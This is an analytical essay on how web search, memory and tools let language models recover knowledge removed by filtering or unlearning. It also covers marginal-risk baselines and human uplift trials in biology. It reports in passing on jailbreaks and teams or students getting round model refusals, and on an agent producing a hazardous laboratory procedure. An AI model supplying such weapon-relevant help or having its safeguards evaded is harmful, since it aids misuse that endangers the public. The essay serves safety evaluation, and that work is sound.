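# Web search, retrieval and tools as ways around knowledge removal in language models

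## What knowledge removal does, and how a system with tools gets round it

A large language model produces text from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The weights store the facts that the model can state unaided. A few of these facts could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers have mostly dealt with this by training models to refuse requests for such information, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave the weights without certain knowledge, so that the model has no dangerous information to give even when its refusals fail.

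But many models now search the web, open files, run code and operate scientific software, and a search can return exactly what a developer removed from the weights. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this tool-mediated recovery. How much it matters depends on what removal does to a model.

### Filtering, unlearning and the test for both

Pretraining data filtering deletes documents on a subject before training, so that the model never learns from them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a simple version on its Alignment Science Blog: a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) scores every document for harmfulness, the developer removes those above a threshold, and training starts from scratch on the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) adds a keyword search before the classifier. Documents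 with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, about 92% of the pretraining documents, pass without further review. The classifier reads only the rest, to keep those that share vocabulary with the hazardous subject but are not about it. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A model can still learn hazardous facts from documents that the filter misses, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which filters single tokens (the word fragments a model reads), found that filtering can still work despite labelling errors if the pretraining run is large enough. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes an OpenAI document in which the company says it filtered the training data of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

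Unlearning trains a finished model further to suppress or erase knowledge it already holds. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a widely cited method, RMU, which works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading. Training minimises a sum of two losses, L = L_forget + α · L_retain. The forget loss measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from a target that does not carry the knowledge. The retain loss measures how far the activations on ordinary Wikipedia text have drifted from the original model's, and α sets the weight of this loss. Accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions fell nearly to chance, while general knowledge mostly survived. But the models also lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the harmless subjects nearest to the hazardous ones. Another concern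 is that unlearning may hide knowledge without destroying it. Li and colleagues tested for this by training simple classifiers on the activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues, however, point to later work in which a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid the safeguards that developers had added to finished models.

The questions in those tests come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released with their method. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so its questions cover less dangerous material that serves as a proxy because it correlates with the dangerous kind. Domain experts removed any question they judged sensitive.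 Li and colleagues checked the correlation using 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Their models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

WMDP scores still need careful interpretation. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore built a subset that leaves out questions other models could guess from the options alone, and another version in which the model never sees the options side by side. More important for what follows, WMDP is usually a closed-book test, in which the model answers from its weights. In an open-book test, the model also gets relevant text with the question. A chance-level score on WMDP therefore shows how a model performs without reference material, but most systems now in use can look things up.

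### How an agent arrives at an answer

A model's context is everything it is given to answer from, including the user's prompt, any documents the system has fetched and the output of any tools. The model computes its answer from its weights and the context together. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection, such as a company's manuals, for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the context, as a fixed step before the model answers. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next, so the model itself chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

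Chen and colleagues write one run of an agent as a trajectory:

τ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, a_K, o_K, y)

Here x is the user's question, each a is an action, each o is the observation that comes back from the tool, and y is the final response. One of their own cases shows the parts at work. Among the subjects they had a small model unlearn was the novelist Stephen King, and one test question asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, a collection that influenced him. Closed-book, the unlearned model gave "R. L. Stewart", which is wrong. With tools the run goes like this:

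1. The question x enters the context.
2. The model writes a tool call, a₁. This is only a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and a query in it.
3. Software around the model reads the call, runs the search and appends the result, o₁, to the context.
4. The model now reads the question, its own call and the result. It can call a tool again, which adds a₂ and o₂, or it can finish.
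5. It writes the final response y. In this case y was "H. P. Lovecraft", which is correct.

The model's weights were the same when it gave the wrong answer and when it gave the right one. The original model, before any unlearning, also got the question wrong without tools (it named Robert Bloch), and it also reached Lovecraft once it could search, after a second query returned an encyclopedia entry on the title story. "Recovery" is therefore a slightly too strong word, because the search supplied a fact that the model couldn't produce even before anyone tried to remove it. A developer who compares an unlearned agent only with the original model's closed-book score will miss this, since tools can let a system answer questions that it could never answer from its weights alone.

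### Three channels

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, separate three channels through which a fact can reach an agent's answer.

The weights are the channel that filtering and unlearning address.

Persistent memory is whatever the agent stores between sessions, including old conversations, summaries of them, user profiles and fetched documents. Facts get copied within this store. For example, a user mentions something in conversation, and the agent summarizes the conversation, adds the summary to a search index, and copies a line from it into a profile. Deleting the original conversation then leaves several copies behind, some in a form that a keyword search would not find.

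An agent can use tools to retrieve material it has never stored. Deleting anything inside the system does not affect this access, because the text is on someone else's server.

Memory and tools are both a problem for knowledge removal because they put their contents into the context. In the memory experiments of Lin and colleagues, for example, the system adds the stored records to the prompt and leaves the weights as they are. A user who pastes a document into the prompt does the same thing by hand. The three channels differ in who controls them and how they could be cleaned, but a model can only get a fact from its weights or its context, and knowledge removal changes only the weights.

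It is not always obvious whether an answer came from a search or from the model's weights. Chen and colleagues asked their unlearned model where Stephen King was born. Without tools, it answered about Robert Louis Stevenson and said Edinburgh. As an agent, it ran a search, reported that the search had yielded no specific result, and then gave the right answer, Portland, Maine, citing "general knowledge". The fact was apparently still in the weights, and running the model as an agent was enough to bring it out. Chen and colleagues count a run as a leak if the final response reveals the target, whatever the source. That seems right for judging a product, since the user gets the answer either way, but a developer deciding what to repair has to read the whole trajectory to find the source.

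### Why a claim about the weights is not a claim about the system

The early case for knowledge removal, made by Li and colleagues in 2024, was that an unlearned model would be safe even after a successful jailbreak because it would still lack the knowledge. They tested this on two questions, using an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to break a model's refusals. The attack got answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. The test was very small, and it gave the model nothing to read. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could use hazardous text in the context even though they had never learned the subject. A year later Chen and colleagues found that unlearned models did much better on supposedly forgotten material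 once they had tools.

Some premises of the general argument behind these results are more secure than others, so it helps to state them one at a time.

1. Filtering and unlearning change the weights and nothing else.
2. A model's answer depends on its weights and its context together.
3. Tools can bring the missing knowledge into the context, or bring in material from which the model can work it out.
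4. After removal, the model can still read a text, combine it with others and reason about what they say.
5. Therefore a system with tools can give answers that its weights alone could not.

Premises 1 and 2 describe how the methods and the models work. Premise 4 holds more or less by design, because developers want models that can read, and the retain loss in unlearning is meant to protect such general abilities. It can fail for a single subject if further training damages the model's handling of text on that subject, but that takes a separate intervention. Premise 3 is the most uncertain. It is plainly true of facts about a famous novelist, but less clearly true of knowledge that is unpublished, scattered across many specialist papers, or learned only through laboratory practice. A developer therefore has to find out how well the argument applies to the subject at hand.

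Lin and colleagues give a definition that makes the gap between the two claims exact. They take the recoverability of some target knowledge from an agent A to be

Rec(A) = sup E[S(τ)]

where S scores how much of the target a trajectory τ gives away, E averages over the questions about the target, and the supremum (in effect, the maximum) runs over all the conditions under test and all the strategies open to the person asking. Suppose the only condition is direct questioning with no tools. Then a low Rec is the ordinary claim that unlearning has worked. Adding search to the list of conditions can raise the maximum or leave it where it was, but it can never lower it. A closed-book result is thus a lower bound on what the whole system will reveal, and someone who cares about safety needs an upper bound. The definition also limits how much useful performance the agent may lose, so a developer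 cannot meet it just by switching off every tool.

Even perfect removal would not keep dangerous knowledge out of reach of a model with a web browser. Suppose a filter worked for models of any size and left no information about the dangerous subject in the weights. The model would score at chance on WMDP and lose nothing on tests of harmless knowledge, and no prompt or further training would get round the filter. The model could still obtain the dangerous knowledge by searching the web and reasoning about what it found. To prevent this, the developer must train the model not to use its tools for such purposes, or must monitor the system while it runs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one way to monitor it, using classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs and block content that looks harmful.

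A perfect filter is probably impossible. People once worked out the dangerous parts of biology and chemistry from the ordinary parts, and a capable enough model that has learned the ordinary parts well might do the same without tools. This further weakens removal, because the model would already have material for the reasoning in premise 4 before its first search.

I think the filter is still useful to a developer with good monitoring, because monitoring can fail. Anthropic concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. A model that lacks the knowledge is some insurance for when a monitor misses something and the tools happen not to supply the answer. Monitoring also needs someone to run it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its weights private can monitor the model, whereas anyone who downloads public weights can alter the model as they like.

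A successful lookup doesn't always mean that removal has failed. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the system must not disclose the target at all, as when a publisher wants a book's contents kept out of its answers. With hazardous knowledge, the concern is whether the system makes harm easier. The argument from premises 1 to 5 establishes that the system can reach the knowledge, but not that it makes harm easier, because a person with a browser may be able to reach the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that where a search tool is enough to find the harmful information, the model is likely to add little, because people could use the same tool without the model.

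## Choosing the comparison: what anyone can already find online

Sceptics argue that removing dangerous material from a model protects nobody if the material is already on the internet, and that it may remove some useful scientific knowledge too. Companies use the same argument to defend their products. In The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, a Google spokesperson says that some alarming conversations with its Gemini model contained publicly available information. An OpenAI spokesperson says much the same about the case of a man whom Indian police accused of planning an attack after consulting ChatGPT.

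### When a public source makes a model harmless

*Propaganda or Science*, an essay attacking the evidence behind proposals to ban powerful open-weight models, sets two conditions for restricting a model. Its Principle of Substitution requires evidence that the model gives people information they couldn't easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. Its Blocker Principle requires evidence that a lack of such information is a significant part of what stops people from making weapons. The essay argues that the main obstacle to making an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

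Both conditions are reasonable, but a lot depends on what "easily" means. The essay counts a source as a substitute if using it involves "only a little inconvenience". An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that is cautious about the whole subject similarly describes much or all of the information as available to anyone with "above average search capabilities". Many people don't have those capabilities, and a search agent supplies them.

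The Blocker Principle depends on how the obstacles combine. *Propaganda or Science* reasons that if missing knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only 0.1% of it. This treats difficulty as a sum, but when every step of a project must succeed, it behaves more like a product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 60% chance of getting each of five steps right, and so a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of finishing. Advice that raises each step to 70% raises the chance of finishing to about 17%. But if the project also needs a material that only one such person in a thousand can obtain, both chances shrink a thousandfold and the advice adds very little in absolute terms. The value of removing information therefore depends on how tightly the necessary materials are controlled. Controls on nuclear material can be very tight, but an attack on a computer network may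 need no controlled material at all.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the sceptic's question into a method. They use the term marginal risk for the risk that a model adds beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. They had open-weight models in mind, but a developer can ask the same question about any system. For each kind of misuse, the analyst should:

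1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without the model;
3. describe the defences that exist without the model;
4. give evidence of what the model adds, given that risk and those defences;
5. consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One had examined what open models could tell a malicious user about dangerous pathogens. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), that study did not compare the models' answers with what was widely available on the internet. Without that comparison, readers who agree on what a model produced can still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

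They also worked through two cases of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because attackers have long had tools for this and defenders can use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had been making such images in Photoshop for years, but the models let non-experts make them with far less effort. The images are a counterexample to the simple form of the sceptic's argument, because the harm was already possible and the models still made it worse.

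Kapoor and colleagues lean towards the sceptics on biology, suggesting that access to information may not be a major barrier and that the stronger interventions may come later in the process. They also say their framework can't settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover risks that nobody has thought of yet.

### What publication leaves undone

Someone who wants to use a public fact still has to find it, tell it apart from the errors around it, combine it with other facts, and work out what went wrong when the first attempt fails. The main replies to the sceptics are about this work.

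*Biosecurity and AI risks and opportunities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts a search engine, which returns ten web pages loosely related to a topic, with a chatbot, which can bring up the right information at the right time. A search engine also depends on the user knowing what to ask. An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release. He told the New York Times that the chatbot was answering questions he "hadn't thought to ask it", The Star reports.

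For a novice, choosing which information to trust may be harder than finding it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an internet cluttered with contradictory and misleading information. When two pages disagree, a reader needs some expertise to know which is right, so a correct page can be public and still be of little use to the people a developer worries about most. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse*, a paper that *Propaganda or Science* quotes and criticises, says that language models can combine sources and fit an explanation to what the user already knows. The paper concedes that it's an open question how much better they are at this than search engines.

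Web pages help least with troubleshooting. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares a model to technical support that talks someone through a complicated computer problem, though here the process might last weeks or months. He also writes that genomes are available online, but that certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not and never have been. Some of this know-how is tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words. Anthropic's examples include the visual cues that show how a reaction is going, and parts of a procedure that nobody writes down.

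The reply from tacit knowledge is weaker than the others. A language model also learns mostly from text, so if it has picked up laboratory know-how, it must have found traces of it in writing or worked it out from other things it had read. A patient searcher might do the same. Tacit knowledge also may not be much of a barrier, since even the people with only the internet did surprisingly well in a very small laboratory pilot by Anthropic.

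These replies describe plausible mechanisms, but most include no measurements. One of Anthropic's early warnings drew on more than 150 hours of experts trying to get dangerous information out of its models. *Propaganda or Science* fairly complains that the announcement didn't report whether those experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information on the web. Finding out what the model contributes requires giving the same task to people who don't have the model.

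### Why search agents cut both ways

If finding, selecting, combining and troubleshooting are what make a model dangerous, it can be dangerous without hazardous facts in its weights. It can do much of that work on text it has just retrieved, which has not been through any filtering or unlearning. One scientist asked Google's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, for a hazardous laboratory procedure. According to The Star, it returned 8,000 words that were not entirely accurate, but the scientist thought they could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. Google says its newest models no longer answer that request. The report does not separate what the model already knew from what it found, so it doesn't show how much removing knowledge from the model would have helped.

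Sceptics' claim that the material is all online is a good reason to expect removal to fail in a system with search, but it doesn't show that such a system is harmless. An agent with its own search tool can also help novices with the problems that defenders of removal cite in reply, which are that search engines are clumsy and novices get lost.

Removal can still take away knowledge in the weights that a search doesn't return. This might come from a page that has since disappeared or sits behind a paywall, or from scattered remarks that the model connected during training. Removal may also take away some of the background the model needs to choose a good query or notice a bad source. How much this matters will vary with the subject and the quality of the search tool, so a developer has to measure it.

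### Measuring uplift with four groups

The quantity to measure is uplift, the gain in success over the internet-only baseline when people also have the model:

uplift = P(success | model and internet) − P(success | internet alone)

P is the share of people who succeed at a fixed task in a fixed time. Anthropic uses this kind of comparison in its planning trials, where participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical weapons project. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

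The internet-only group now needs more careful setup because search engines put AI-written answers above their results. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* counts these answers among the language models that the public uses every day. If the control group can read them, the trial compares one language model with another. The organisers have to switch them off or state that their baseline includes them.

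A developer needs only two groups to test whether a model provides uplift, but at least four to test whether knowledge removal reduces that uplift and whether the reduction persists once the model can search. The success rates in this table are invented.

| What participants have | Success rate (invented) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | (baseline) |
| Internet and the full model with search | 25% | 15 points |
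| Internet and the removed model with search | 22% | 12 points |
| Internet and the removed model with screened search | 14% | 4 points |

The removed model is the same model after filtering or unlearning. In screened search, software checks the retrieved text and blocks or edits hazardous passages before the model reads them.

In this example, removal alone cuts uplift by a fifth, from 15 points to 12. Adding the screen cuts it to 4. The remaining 4 points come from help that neither safeguard blocks, such as planning, explanations of ordinary science, and hazardous text that the screen misses.

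Leaving out any of the groups would lead to a mistake. Without the internet-only group, a developer would see 14% of people succeed with the safest version and could not know that 10% would have succeeded anyway. Without the full model, the developer could not tell whether removal had any effect. The model with knowledge removed and unscreened search is probably the easiest group to leave out, since nobody plans to sell that version. But a developer who compared only the full model with the finished product would see success fall from 25% to 14% and might credit removal with all 11 points, when 8 of them came from the screen.

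All four groups should keep their own ordinary browser. If the people with the screened system lose theirs, the trial partly measures the effect of taking away the internet, and their success rate could even fall below 10%. Keeping the browser also exposes a gap in any screen that checks only the model's own searches, because a participant can find a page and paste it into the prompt.

A fifth group, with the full model and screened search, would show whether removal is still worthwhile once the screen is in place. If 15% of that group succeeded, removal would be lowering the success rate by only 1 point, from 15% to 14%. But if the full model could supply from memory most of what the screen blocked, the rate might be 21%. Removal would then be lowering it by 7 points, more than twice its effect with open search. Removal and screening can each have little effect alone but a large effect when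 combined, because each blocks a source of information that the other leaves open.

Detecting small differences also takes large trials. The usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power) gives about 100 people per group to tell 25% from 10%, and more than 3,000 per group to tell 25% from 22%. Few developers will recruit thousands of people to test one safeguard, so most will probably have to estimate the effect of removal from automated runs of the agent and keep human trials for comparisons where they expect a larger difference.

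Uplift should be reported in percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. Heart attacks kill far more people, so the same 5% rise means many more extra deaths. When Amodei writes that models may be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success", the reader needs to know the starting likelihood. A rise from 10% to 25% adds 15 percentage points and a rise from 0.1% to 0.25% adds only 0.15, though both multiply the likelihood by 2.5.

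### When the alternative is another AI system

An internet-only baseline describes what people could do before they had language models. Today someone could instead download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and connect it to a search tool. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as rapidly closing the performance gap with closed ones, and nobody can recall them after release.

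Suppose that every group in the table also has such an unrestricted agent, that people succeed 20% of the time with it (again an invented figure), and that they use whichever system works better for them. If the full and removed models still bring success rates of 25% and 22%, the uplift of the full model is now 5 points and that of the removed model is 2. The screened system has zero uplift, because people succeed only 14% of the time with it and so switch to the open-weight agent.

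The full model now looks much safer, though it hasn't changed. Screening, which cut 8 points against the internet-only baseline, now cuts 2. Removal still cuts 3, but only because the model with knowledge removed is still better than the open-weight agent. If the open-weight agent reached 25%, neither safeguard would cut anything. For users who are able and willing to set up that agent, a company might be right to conclude that its safeguards are a waste of money. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that the expertise and computing power needed to run an open model can still keep people from using it. The internet-only figures still apply to those people.

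The new baseline also hides 10 points of risk, because the open-weight agent had already raised success from 10% to 20%. Most critics of marginal risk worry about this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and warns that under the second, each new model can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. Suppose a rule allows each release to add up to 5 points over the best model already out, and five successive releases each add 4. Every release passes, but success ends up 20 points higher than at the start. Against a fixed internet-only baseline, the second release would have failed.

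*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can get any increase in risk past a marginal-risk rule by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies' small steps in the same month add up to a large one. It also argues that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. Commenters disputed the arithmetic because the risks from several developers overlap and don't simply add up. The objection about small steps still holds, because it applies even to a single developer.

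Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety frameworks of at least six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Using competitors' models as the baseline could let a company relax its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can judge a rival's model well enough to do this safely, because developers struggle to evaluate even their own. They add that some harms grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model can cause further harm even if it is no more capable than the first.

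Developers of open-weight models have the least excuse for using a baseline that shifts with each release, because every model they release permanently becomes part of it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope". OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes that standard as a moving target and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

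It is sensible to report both baselines. The internet-only figure shows how much AI has added to the danger, and the comparison with an open-weight agent shows how much of that a single company can still prevent. California's 2025 law on large AI developers, SB 53, excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). On a plain reading, a developer can cite a textbook or a website to show that information is already public, but not another company's model. It is less clear whether forty scattered pages are "substantially similar" to the single answer that an agent puts together from them.

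## What trials with an internet-only group have found

Two trials published in January 2024 and two published in February 2026 compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Neither of the 2024 trials found a statistically significant benefit from the model. The results of the 2026 trials appear to conflict, because novices answering biology questions at a computer did much better with models, but novices in a laboratory completed a sequence of tasks no more often with models than without.

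### The early trials of written plans

In an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. There were four scenarios, and in each one team had only the internet while two teams also had a language model from summer 2023 (one of two, neither of them named). Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores:

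V = √(B × O)

Under this scoring method, a plan's strength in operations or biology cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall.

Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and those written without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect of roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the exercise could easily have missed a modest gain.

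A team's makeup seemed to matter more than its access to a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one scenario. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all 15 despite their access to a model. The other team was skilled at getting past refusals and scored highest, at 5.24. But Mouton and colleagues attribute its biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers, and the judges did not discuss its plan as a group, a step in which they had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

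One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The result might therefore have been different without the models' safeguards. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objects that RAND's conclusion about the risk of an attack may be too strong for a study that tested only planning.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants answered five written questions, one for each stage of making a biological threat, and the graders didn't know who had used the model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without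 it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although it notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only test.

The experts' larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more from a model. They had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent noticeable time trying to get round its refusals. Participants with GPT-4 also scored higher for completeness, but this may be partly because models write long answers and people don't always write down every detail they find.

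OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material participants found with ordinary searches. It concluded that access to a laboratory and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck than information. Neither early trial could test this, because participants didn't have to make anything.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report an eight-week trial, run in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They blocked AI-written search summaries for the internet-only group.

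Participants attempted five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tested basic measuring skills. Participants received a goal for each task but had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

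Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). This result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because it was one of several comparisons and having a model could have affected attendance.

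Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. They estimated the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

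The 1.4 applies to one task, so multiplying it across the three core tasks to get a factor of 2.7 would be a mistake. The same analysis gave 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the group with models than in the internet-only group. Models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further in them, and some of these people might have finished with more time.

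Hong and colleagues also found that both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but the two groups reached correct requests at similar rates.

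### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that needed no laboratory. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, worked through six of the sets over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on the longer coding and design problems, usually one each, with or without models. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

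Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones), not the share of answers that were right. Someone who is right 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, and multiplying that by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. Measured accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The confidence interval on the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which from the same starting point means an accuracy between about 12% and 27%.

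The effect is large even at the low end of the interval. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The novices' very low scores without models are also partly due to the marking. Several of the tests ask for every correct statement in a list, so one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, novices with models still did better.

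Ten people produced the answers to six of the eight sets, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of answers. A few participants also came across some of the questions online, so the organisers ended one set early. These problems might shift the estimate, but they probably don't explain an effect this large.

Models working alone usually scored higher than novices working with them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with access to several models scored 25.3%. The novices were losing correct information somewhere between the model's answer and the one they submitted.

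### Why the results differ

The results seem to conflict partly because of how they are expressed. Models raised accuracy at the computer by about 12 percentage points, from 5%, and success at growing cells by 13.5 points, from 55%. The first gain looks much larger as a ratio because it starts from a lower base. So the laboratory trial did not find that models are useless for practical work. But the gain in growing cells could be due to chance, and there was no sign of a similar gain for the core sequence as a whole.

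On a written test, a novice can also get full marks by copying a model's correct answer. Answers from novices with models were longer and more often had the step-by-step structure typical of model output, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that many contained text written by the models. In a laboratory, someone has to carry out the advice, often over several days, and one mistake can ruin the result.

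The questions in a written test also help the novice. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write biology benchmark questions in technical language. A novice can paste such a question straight into a chatbot. Participants in the laboratory had only a goal and a list of materials, so they first had to work out what to ask. When something failed, they had to notice it and describe it to the model in words or pictures, and 40% never uploaded an image.

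Models also seem to have helped least with the hardest laboratory work. Many people without a model learned to grow cells, possibly because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Choosing the right pieces for assembling DNA is an information problem that a model might have solved, but the models were often wrong and the novices would have struggled to notice.

I would therefore use the computer results to judge how well a system supplies knowledge, and the laboratory results to judge whether people can turn that knowledge into something physical. The gap between the two may be much smaller for a cyberattack, because the work takes place on a computer and the model's output can be the tool, but none of the four trials tested this.

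Both 2026 trials used models from mid-2025, so the laboratory result is weak evidence of what current models would do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since better models, more practised users and connections to laboratory automation could increase the effect.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a difference that really exists. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

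n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value of z₁ depends on how strictly the trial guards against false alarms, and the value of z₂ on how much power it needs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. Suppose 5% of people succeed with the internet and 10% succeed with a model as well. Then:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 430

A trial with two equal groups needs about 860 people in total to detect a doubling from 5% to 10%. With a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, it needs about 680.

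Hong and colleagues had about 76 people per group. They had expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core sequence, a gap that 75 people per group would detect with 90% power in a one-sided test. Only 6.6% of the internet-only group completed it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. With a rate of 6.6% in the internet-only group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It was too small even for the task where models seemed to help most, since reliably distinguishing 55.3% from 68.8% takes about 200 people per group.

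Repeating the trial with 860 people for eight weeks would be very expensive. It would help to choose tasks that a fair number of novices can complete and to record how far each person gets. A larger pilot would also give a better estimate of the baseline before the organisers set the size of the main trial.

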